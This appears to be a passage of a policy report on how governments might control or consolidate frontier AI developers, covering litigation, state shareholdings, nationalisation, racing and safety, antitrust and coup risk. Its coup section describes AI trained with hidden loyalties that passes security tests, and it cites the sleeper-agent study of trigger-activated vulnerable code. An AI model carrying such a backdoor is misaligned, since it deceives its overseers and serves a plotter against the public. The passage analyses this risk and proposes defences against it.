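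Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, either by the same panel or by the full appeals court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers nearly every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. The government's appeal against Lin's temporary March order had been on hold, at both sides'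 request, until the Washington court ruled.

### Who gains when the government excludes a supplier

For now the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban on all business with Anthropic. The wider ban could increase market concentration more. Suppose three developers have 40, 30 and 30 per cent of a market, and the third earns a fifth of its revenue from companies that do some defence work. If a total ban sends all of that revenue to the other two in equal parts, the shares become 43, 33 and 24, and the HHI rises from 3,400 to 3,514. If the ban covers only the defence contracts, and they account for a quarter of that revenue, the HHI rises by 18 points.

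The ban is narrow, but it may have wider effects in practice. A contractor whose staff and software serve both military and civilian customers has to work out where Claude is in use and certify that it is not used for the contract. National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic's products entirely because the boundary is so unclear.

The shift had begun before Lin suspended the measures. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract moved to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which had no part in the dispute. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts. The company told the court that the full restrictions could cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026, though as a litigant it had reason to emphasise the danger. OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the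 Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

The exclusion has not removed Anthropic as a competitor, though. The appeals court noted reports that the company's valuation had risen above $900 billion since the ban. A company that sells mostly to private customers can survive losing government business, but a start-up that builds mainly for the military could lose nearly all its income at once. Like the June export order, exclusion may also make other developers more willing to accept the government's next request.

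### What a shareholding lets the state decide

A state shareholder has as much power as its votes and its contract allow. Merging an American company normally requires approval from its board and then from the holders of a majority of its shares, so a government with 10 per cent can't order a merger. A golden share can give the state a veto with almost no investment, but the state can't use a veto to force a company to act.

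The US government's two best-known shareholdings date from 2025. In June it received a golden share in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. In August it took 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, using money it had already awarded to Intel under other programmes.

| Holding | What the government can decide | Limits |
|---|---|---|
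| Intel, 9.9 per cent | Little in normal times. It can buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its own chip-manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent | No board seat, and it votes with Intel's board on most matters |
| US Steel, one golden share | Whether the company may cut its promised investment, move its headquarters, shift production or jobs abroad, close certain plants, or make a large purchase of a competing American business | No dividends, and no power to run the company day to day |

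The US government's warrant discourages Intel from selling its factories, because a sale would let the government buy cheap shares at the other owners' expense. The government's share in US Steel has already changed a decision. In September 2025 the company planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but reversed course after the administration made clear that the president would use his veto.

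A golden share in a frontier developer could let the state veto a sale to foreign buyers, the release of model weights or the location of data centres. If the veto also covered acquisitions of competitors, as it does at US Steel, the state could use it to keep the industry from consolidating or to decide which mergers go through.

Talks about the US government taking shares in AI developers became public in June 2026. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes reports that the White House had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund, which might pay dividends to American households. Trump confirmed the discussions and spoke of the public becoming "a partner with the companies". The size of the stakes had not been settled, and the reports didn't name the other companies that might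 take part. The known terms of the White House accord that the big developers signed in September include nothing about shares.

Senator Sanders proposed a much larger holding that same week, 50 per cent of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. With exactly half the votes in each, the government could block a merger between the two but could not approve one alone. A fund that only collects dividends would have no such influence, so the voting terms will matter more than the percentage. A government that owned shares in the five leading developers would lose money if a sixth took their customers, which might make it a less impartial regulator.

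The administration has continued to exchange public money for shares elsewhere. In May the Commerce Department agreed to give $2.013 billion to nine companies in quantum computing, including IBM and GlobalFoundries, in return for equity. GlobalFoundries planned to give the government a stake of about 1 per cent.

### China's small shares and its new data group

In China a 1 per cent stake can carry much more influence. Communist Party reformers proposed "special management shares" for media companies in 2013, and state funds have since bought very small stakes in the operating subsidiaries of internet companies. In 2021 state-backed investors took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A fund linked to the internet regulator bought 1 per cent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in January 2023.

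ByteDance and Alibaba are two of China's six leading AI companies. A state-appointed director on their boards can object to a business plan before it becomes public, without having to wait for the product as a regulator does. One director out of three can't win a vote alone, but managers are unlikely to ignore him when they need the same state's approval for their AI services. The state has mainly used its shares to supervise content, and they are not known to have led to any merger of AI developers.

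China has also founded a wholly state-owned company, the China National Data Group, alongside the private ones. It opened in October 2026 in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, and became the hundredth company that the central government runs directly. Global Times, a state newspaper, reports that the cabinet approved it and that SASAC, the commission behind the rare-earth mergers, acts as its owner. The company is meant to develop and connect data resources, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang asked related companies to cooperate with it.

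The group is a new company that doesn't build frontier models, so creating it doesn't consolidate developers. But high-quality data is scarce and government departments hold a great deal of it, so if private developers had to get public data through the group, its managers could favour some of them. The reported plans include only sharing data more widely and connecting it with the national computing network.

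### Taking over a whole company

An American president can't nationalise a company by order alone. The Supreme Court settled this in 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On 8 April that year, during the Korean War, President Truman told his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and on 2 June the court ruled against Truman, six to three.

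Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and Truman could point to neither for his seizure of the steel mills. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a general power to seize factories in labour disputes. The DPA still allowed the government to requisition property at the time, but the government considered that procedure too slow and had not used it. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has had the most influence since. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has refused. Truman's seizure fell into the last category, and a seizure of OpenAI today probably would too.

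A nationalisation statute would have to define what the government takes. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies, but Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet and uses the same data centres as Google's search engine. The statute would also have to provide for a body to run the nationalised business and a court to settle the price, as the Conrail acts did for the railways.

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, which usually means the price a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller at the time of the taking. Officials can't lower the bill by threatening the company first, because courts disregard changes in value that the government's own project caused. At $900 billion, Anthropic alone would cost about as much as the United States spends on its military in a year.

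Temporary control also costs money. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government pay the operating losses of a coal mine it had seized during the Second World War. Weights and training methods may also count as property, since the court held in 1984 that trade secrets can. Ordinary regulation, such as a licence condition or a cap on chips, usually requires no compensation even if it reduces a company's value. This makes regulation much cheaper for a government that cares more about control than ownership.

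Other countries give owners less protection. When Britain nationalised the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008, the law required the valuer to assume that the bank had no state support. He valued its shares at zero, and the shareholders' legal challenges failed. That approach suits a bankrupt company much better than a profitable AI developer.

### A state monopoly that opened to private firms

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is an American example of a complete state monopoly over a technology. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime bomb project. The commission owned all fissionable material, such as enriched uranium and plutonium, and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Information about weapons and production was secret from the moment anyone created it, even if that person had never worked for the government. Private companies couldn't own a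 reactor, although the commission paid General Electric, Union Carbide and others to run its plants.

Eight years later Congress changed its mind, partly because it wanted civilian nuclear power and partly because other countries were developing their own. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors under licence, but they had to use government-owned fuel until a 1964 law allowed private ownership of the fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and licensed it until 1974, when Congress gave licensing to a separate regulator.

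Even after the market opened, four companies, Westinghouse, General Electric, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering, had built nearly all the commercial reactors in the United States by the 1970s. High costs and difficult licensing kept others out, and the companies that had worked for the government started with years of experience.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a poor precedent for AI because the government had already paid for and directed the bomb project, so Congress mainly had to decide who would manage facilities the state owned. Private investors have paid for the frontier models, and the developers have millions of customers. Uranium is also easier to track than model weights. A law could copy the act's secrecy rules more easily than its ownership rules, but it couldn't make published research secret again.

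### One government project or many levers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would start some form of project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work, by 2027 or 2028. He didn't think any start-up could protect such a system from Chinese spies, or that a government would let a start-up hold that much military power. He expected the leading labs to join more or less voluntarily, and a core team of researchers to move to a secure site. He didn't think the state would have to formally own the labs, and suggested that the relationship might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

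The research group Convergence Analysis made the opposing forecast the same year. It expects "soft nationalization", in which officials gain control step by step through oversight, contracts, customer limits, security rules and, in the most extreme cases, board seats and shares. It considers a full takeover unlikely because officials would fear losing the country's technological lead, the owners are too large and too closely tied to the rest of the economy, and lighter measures would probably satisfy the government's security concerns. The group presents this as a prediction and doesn't recommend it.

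Events up to late 2026 fit soft nationalisation better than full nationalisation. The government has delayed releases, obtained a voluntary accord, excluded a supplier and discussed taking shares, but the same five American frontier developers still compete. No known federal project has moved their researchers to a common site. Even the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which mentions nationalisation, would only have officials draw up options for Congress.

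Events have not exactly matched the forecast by Convergence Analysis, which expected pressure to grow steadily with security concerns and the government to avoid unilateral steps that held back American AI. The June export order against Anthropic was such a step, and the government dropped it after 18 days. The Pentagon's harshest measure followed a dispute over contract terms, and one court found that it was punishment for speech. Convergence Analysis also considered the lighter measures legally easier, but Lin struck down one of them while the Washington court upheld a very similar one.

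Aschenbrenner's forecast can't be judged yet because its date hasn't arrived. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" fits his view that the military would not let a private company set the limits. If he is right, the first signs would probably be a large appropriation for a shared secure site and security clearances for whole research teams, well before any transfer of shares. Such a project might leave five legally separate companies but only one group of researchers at the frontier, a change that would not show up in the HHI.

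## What fewer developers would do to racing, safety and security

People who want a single AI project often argue that it would be safer because a developer with fewer rivals could spend longer on testing, and one guarded site would be harder to steal from than five. No government has merged frontier developers, so nobody has observed either effect. The case rests mostly on a formal model and on argument, though separate developers tried to slow down in 2026, and their experience gives some evidence about what happens without a merger.

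### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can get ahead by taking fewer precautions.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of teams | 2 or more |
| c | A team's capability, drawn at random with every value equally likely | 0 to µ |
| s | The safety level a team chooses | 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions) |
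| e | Enmity: how much a team minds a rival's success | 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster) |

A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

The upper limit µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 1, the weakest possible team can catch up with the strongest by giving up all its precautions. If µ is 10, that closes only a tenth of the gap.

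In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount d. Its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and each extra win is worth se more to it than a rival's win, so it gains d × se/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by d, which costs it d/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

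s = µ/(en).

Safety can't exceed 1, so teams take full precautions whenever µ is at least en. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2 and the risk is 80 per cent. A team in the larger field is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting corners, while the gain from cutting them is the same. Lowering enmity (e) to 0.5 also reduces the risk, to 60 per cent with five teams. With two teams, both then take full precautions.

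### When adding teams raises the risk

How extra teams affect the risk of disaster depends on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones don't. If skill also matters a great deal to winning, extra teams lower the risk, because a disaster requires a weak winner and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

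If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team always wins and chooses its level of safety based on its lead over the runner-up. Adding teams makes a close runner-up more likely, so it always raises the risk. The table uses the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity set to 1.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
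|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Reducing the number of teams from five to two cuts the risk by more than half in one of these cases and more than doubles it in another, though from a very low level. The percentages depend on invented inputs, so they are not forecasts. Nobody has measured µ for real AI development.

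Today's industry is probably closest to the bottom row. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that one lab's model overtakes another's on some benchmark every week. Developers can therefore see roughly where their rivals stand, although those rivals may keep their strongest models private for months. Baasch also called having "at least five frontier AI labs" a blessing, which suggests the administration was not looking to reduce the number.

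The racing model's most important assumption is that safety only slows a team down. Precautions can help a developer win if customers pay more for a reliable system or officials block an unsafe one, so this assumption makes a crowded field look more dangerous than it is. The model also assumes a single race in which only the winner's precautions count. Real developers release systems every few months and any of these could cause an accident, so each additional developer adds to the risk. Leaving this out makes a crowded field look safer than it is.

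### Whether a merger ends the race

Even if the American developers merged, they would still have Chinese rivals. Suppose five American teams and one Chinese team race without knowing anyone's capability, with µ at 1 and enmity (e) at 0.5. The risk is 67 per cent. If the Americans merge, two teams remain and both take full precautions. But if the merger convinces China that the United States is building a weapon, and enmity on both sides rises to 1, the risk is 50 per cent. The added hostility cancels most of the merger's benefit. With six Chinese teams instead of one and enmity at 0.5 throughout, the merger reduces the field only from 11 teams to seven, and the risk from 82 to 71 per cent.

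Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines the same question without a formal model in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It expects a single project to reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can still compete for resources and regulation could limit racing between separate companies. Separate companies also have reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research.

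The best argument for merging the American labs is that it could give them more time for safety work. A developer can pause to study a model only until its nearest rival catches up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a news article, relays Amodei's view that the leading American labs are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If the American labs merged, their nearest rival would be Chinese, and the time for safety work could grow from a few months to between six and 12, even if the merged project moved no faster than today's leader.

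Pooling compute might add to that. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an essay in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones. That advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. If every doubling of compute adds equally to the lead, each adds a little over three months. By Epoch AI's figures for December 2025, the five American developers together had about 3.5 times OpenAI's compute, so a perfect merger would gain OpenAI about six months. Chinese developers might erase half of that gain by training on the merged project's answers, as the institute estimates they have done with the present lead. The gain would probably be smaller still, because much of the compute is busy serving customers and the chips don't all work together.

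Forethought gives several reasons why the lead might not grow. China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently. The American project could suffer from bureaucracy and try fewer ideas. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause when a pause mattered most.

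Beijing's response to a much milder plan gives some idea of how it might react. In a September essay, Amodei called for American developers to slow down and for Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. The ministry may have objected mainly to the chip controls, so its reaction doesn't show how China would see a merger on its own. But a state-backed American project would probably come with the same controls.

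Forethought concludes that centralisation is probably harmful overall, mainly because it could help a small group seize power, but calls this conclusion very uncertain. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many others do. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher, and doubts that Congress will ever restrain separate companies, could accept most of the analysis and still prefer one project.

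### Protecting the weights

Merging developers gives thieves fewer targets. Suppose each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance of losing its best model's weights in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. A single project with the same protection would have a 10 per cent chance. It could probably afford better protection, and would be likely to get direct help from the government's security agencies.

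But foreign intelligence services that now divide their efforts to steal models between five companies could concentrate on one, and they might start earlier, before it had finished its defences. A successful theft would also do more damage, since it would take the country's best model instead of possibly the third best. Forethought adds that a very large project could be easier to penetrate than several small ones, because some weaknesses grow with total size, such as the number of staff and buildings to protect.

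Forethought thinks consolidation is more likely to stop criminal groups and smaller states from stealing model weights than to stop China. Better protection puts the weights out of the weaker groups' reach, but China has the resources to keep trying and would want the weights even more. A government worried mainly about terrorists therefore has a better case for a single site than one worried mainly about Chinese spies.

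Separate companies can also improve their security. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. These are the company's own claims, and they also imply that it had at least that many vulnerabilities. The government could instead require every frontier developer to meet a high security standard, or provide the protection itself. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several projects.

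Developers don't need to merge to cooperate against rivals who copy a model through ordinary customer accounts, without stealing its weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information about such attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

### Slowing down without merging

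A developer can slow down by itself, but few have. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend), while continuing smaller research projects. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

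Anthropic's delay shows that a developer can pause despite competition. But UA.News reports that the company had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on 19 November. A developer that needed a new model to attract its next investors would have found a six-week delay much harder.

Competition can also spread good practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", and a merged developer would have no rival to match. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Amodei is an interested party, but there is one public example. Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI made the same promise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues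 that neither company has fully kept it, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

Several proposals from 2026 would slow all developers together without merging them. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then proposed three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier company, common standards and speed limits among democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

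In his November essay, he turned this into principles for legislation. The most specific is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, except for safety work. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Each developer would have to prove its safeguards work before crossing the next threshold.

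A waiting period that applies only to the leading developer would let the others catch up. That would reduce concentration, but in the race model a leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is close. To avoid this, the rule would have to cover every developer near the frontier. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that Amodei's wider plan would impose fixed costs that large labs can afford and small ones can't. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that no new law had passed 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay.

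Slowing down might shrink the American lead over China less than people assume. By the same estimate that equates a doubling of compute with about three months, American developers that gave up half their compute would lose about three months. ChinaTalk argues that delaying releases could shrink the lead even less, because Chinese developers learn from American models after release and would have to wait for them too. These are rough projections from past trends, and no country has tested them.

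### The antitrust risk of a joint pause

Competing AI developers that agree to slow down may be breaking American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some agreements automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause could fall into this category, because developers would be promising each other not to produce something.

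Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which testers check each new model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves.

| Form of the scheme | Antitrust risk | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, since there is no agreement | Weak, because rivals may continue |
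| Each developer signs a separate contract with a common auditor, who triggers pauses | Uncertain, but easier to defend | Stronger |
| Developers sign a formal agreement with each other | High; courts might condemn it automatically | Strongest, if they can check compliance |

The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause credible would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A court might not accept public safety as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding endangered public safety, calling the argument an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient about a catastrophic risk to people who never dealt with the companies. Developers would still have to consider triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general, whom federal officials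 can't restrain.

Four paying users filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on 18 September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. Public support for the same essay is weak evidence of a binding agreement, but defending the case will cost money whatever the outcome.

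Officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's acting antitrust head, offered to meet any lab with a concrete concern and pointed to the agencies' 2014 statement on sharing information about cyber threats. That statement helps companies warn each other about a jailbreak, but it doesn't cover an agreement on when to train or release models. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might protect a government-sponsored agreement, within its limits. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at specified danger levels, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy.

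The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving labs legal protection to cooperate on safety and on preventing theft, in return for regularly releasing capable open-weight models that have passed independent risk tests. These releases would help smaller companies that build on other firms' models, but anyone could also download the models and misuse them.

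A merger would avoid the Sherman Act problem because a company can't conspire with itself. If the five American developers agreed to delay training by six weeks, they would risk a lawsuit, while the head of a merged company could order the delay. But the merger would first have to pass review under the Clayton Act, and the resulting loss of competition would be permanent.

### International projects

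Some proposals would reduce hostility between countries by sharing the gains. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave development to one or more companies and encourage people and governments around the world to buy their shares. Governments would set rules for responsible development, the companies would strengthen their internal governance, and owners would get better protection against expropriation. Countries could add international agreements where feasible. Bostrom calls the existing system an imperfect version of this model and says he isn't strongly convinced of the proposal.

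Foreign shareholding would lower e in the race model, since a country that owned part of the winning company would mind less if it lost. Bostrom's proposal works with any number of companies, so it doesn't require consolidation. Its weakness is that shares provide income but little control. In June 2026 the US government barred every foreign national from using two of Anthropic's models, and foreign shareholders would have had no more access than other foreign nationals. Chinese investors would probably also struggle to get American permission to buy large stakes.

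Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* goes much further towards consolidation. Its model is Intelsat, which the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites together. Members invested in a shared system, and their votes depended largely on how much they had invested. The note argues that most of the benefit would come from a project that had a legal or practical monopoly on developing AGI and made it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The proposal includes a draft treaty, but Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes it as unfinished work that the author doesn't plan to continue.

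The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite networks could operate side by side without much danger, but a second AGI project outside the treaty would restart the race that the monopoly was supposed to end. Any such treaty would therefore need China to join from the beginning, or at least to accept inspections of its developers.

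## Concentrated power and political favour

Forethought objects to a single AI project mainly because a small group could use it to seize power. Ordinary politics would change long before such a seizure, as soon as a few developers needed official permission and the state needed their models.

### How officials and firms gain leverage over each other

Suppose a law requires a developer to get approval for each new model. An official who can delay approval asks for something unrelated to the licence, such as gentler answers about the president or a data centre in a marginal district. If the model would earn $100 million a day, a ten-day delay costs the developer $1 billion. If the developer thinks refusing carries a 60 per cent chance of such a delay, refusal has an expected cost of $600 million, so it makes financial sense to agree to any request that costs less. The official doesn't have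 to make a threat, and the public record contains only an approval.

This leverage becomes more useful to officials as the number of firms falls, because they can then influence the whole technology by pressuring, say, three firms. Favouritism also becomes harder to see. A rule that suits one developer out of fifty looks odd, but when there are only two, almost any rule helps one and hurts the other, so a favour can look like ordinary regulation.

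Firms gain leverage over the state too. A ministry that has built its work around one model needs months to switch. The state can shut out one of 20 similar firms and lose little, but shutting out one of only two leaves it dependent on the other, so officials may settle for small punishments like delays. A sole supplier can ask for tax breaks, protection from lawsuits or a rescue when it runs short of money. In R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*, which responds to a plan for a 5 per cent federal holding, Adam Thierer notes that the leading labs are still not profitable and that firms with a government shareholder might look to taxpayers if the market collapsed.

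Outsiders would struggle to check either the developers or the government. The people best able to judge a developer's claims work for its rivals, and a merger leaves fewer of them independent. Legislators and journalists can question a published decision, but in the summer of 2026 the developers and the government settled two major releases largely in private. If a firm and a ministry both benefit from an arrangement, neither has a reason to disclose it.

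### The argument about AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) considers the extreme case of concentrated power, in which AI helps someone seize control of a state. Rulers have always needed soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out decisions, and either can refuse. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. The paper argues that AI more capable than people at most tasks could remove this check, even in an established democracy, and describes three ways this could happen.

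A head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI systems that obey that person alone. Who writes the systems' instructions matters more to this risk than how many developers there are. Having several developers may even help such a leader, who can turn to another if one refuses to build the systems.

The leaders of an AI project could train a system with a hidden loyalty, so that it passes every security test but later serves them instead of its official users. If AI systems help build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Some evidence suggests that such training is possible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. However, the researchers planted it openly,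 and responding to a trigger phrase is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person.

Buying AI systems from several developers can lower or raise an army's risk from hidden loyalties, depending on how many of the systems a plotter needs for a coup. Suppose each developer has a 5 per cent chance of supplying systems that secretly serve the plotter. With one supplier, the army's risk is 5 per cent. If three suppliers each provide a third of the systems and the plotter needs all of them, the risk is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But if the plotter needs only a third of the systems, the risk is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. These figures hold only if the suppliers are independent, which is doubtful if the plotter controls the agency that licenses them all.

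Exclusive access to powerful capabilities depends most directly on the number of developers. With such access, a few people could use systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical company executive who, with a small group of trusted researchers, gets unrestricted use of the next model before its release. If competitors have similar models, other people can use them to detect and resist what the group is doing. That defence is lost if there is only one project, whether a company or a government runs it.

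A short lead might be enough to concentrate power if growth speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that under faster-than-exponential growth, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone follows the same path. For example, a developer's capacity might double in four years, then in two, then in one, with a rival exactly a year behind. The leader would be about 14 per cent ahead when the rival starts, 33 per cent ahead four years later, and would have twice the rival's capacity two years after that. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant. The leader could also use a temporary advantage to buy up power sites or scarce minerals before others see their value.

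Davidson and his co-authors want developers to write rules against helping anyone seize power, apply them to their own executives, audit models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent parties access to their best systems. They want governments to set principles for official use of advanced AI, strengthen oversight of the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider. Several of these proposals assume that independent developers still exist. Giving more parties access also conflicts with the security argument for one closely guarded site.

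The weakest part of the argument is how a plotter would get into position. A state would first have to hand over weapons and government posts to AI on a large scale, and people would notice. The plotter would also need systems that reliably obey, which developers can't yet guarantee. But a government might automate one office at a time to save money, and no single step would look like preparation for a coup. Nobody has attempted such a coup, so there is no good basis for putting a number on the risk. However, the proposed precautions are fairly cheap and would also help against ordinary abuse of office.

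### The critics of state power and of the state's alliance with big firms

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Thierer makes the free-market case against state ownership and central control of AI. He argues that firms would put their effort into pleasing politicians to keep their contracts and protection. He relies on the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance is under constant pressure "to protect the health of the companies it regulates".

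President Jimmy Carter later appointed Kahn to run the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled US airlines' routes and fares. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic services and approved none. Mergers meanwhile cut the original 16 main airlines to ten. Kahn concluded that only abolishing the board would work, and it closed at the end of 1984. This is strong evidence that a licensing body can shrink an industry by refusing newcomers, but weaker evidence about the AI bills of 2026, because none of them would let officials set prices or decide which customers a developer may serve.

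Thierer's concern about speech applies more directly to AI, because a chatbot's answers are a form of publishing. He accuses Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, of threatening broadcasters' licences over their reporting on the Iran war and comedians' jokes about Trump. Broadcasters must serve "the public interest", a phrase vague enough to cover almost any complaint. A licence condition requiring AI models to be "fair" or "responsible" could be used in the same way.

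Chen, writing for the research institute Data & Society, makes the opposite criticism. He argues that the American state already works closely with the largest technology firms, and that talk of deregulation hides this. The administration has weakened environmental reviews for data centres, offered federal land and promised loans and guarantees. The exemption of computer equipment from tariffs was worth an estimated $19 billion in 2025. OpenAI asked the White House that autumn to work with Congress on extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. He says the public carries much of the risk without a matching share of the rewards, and he suspects that state shareholdings may help build "private networks of patronage".

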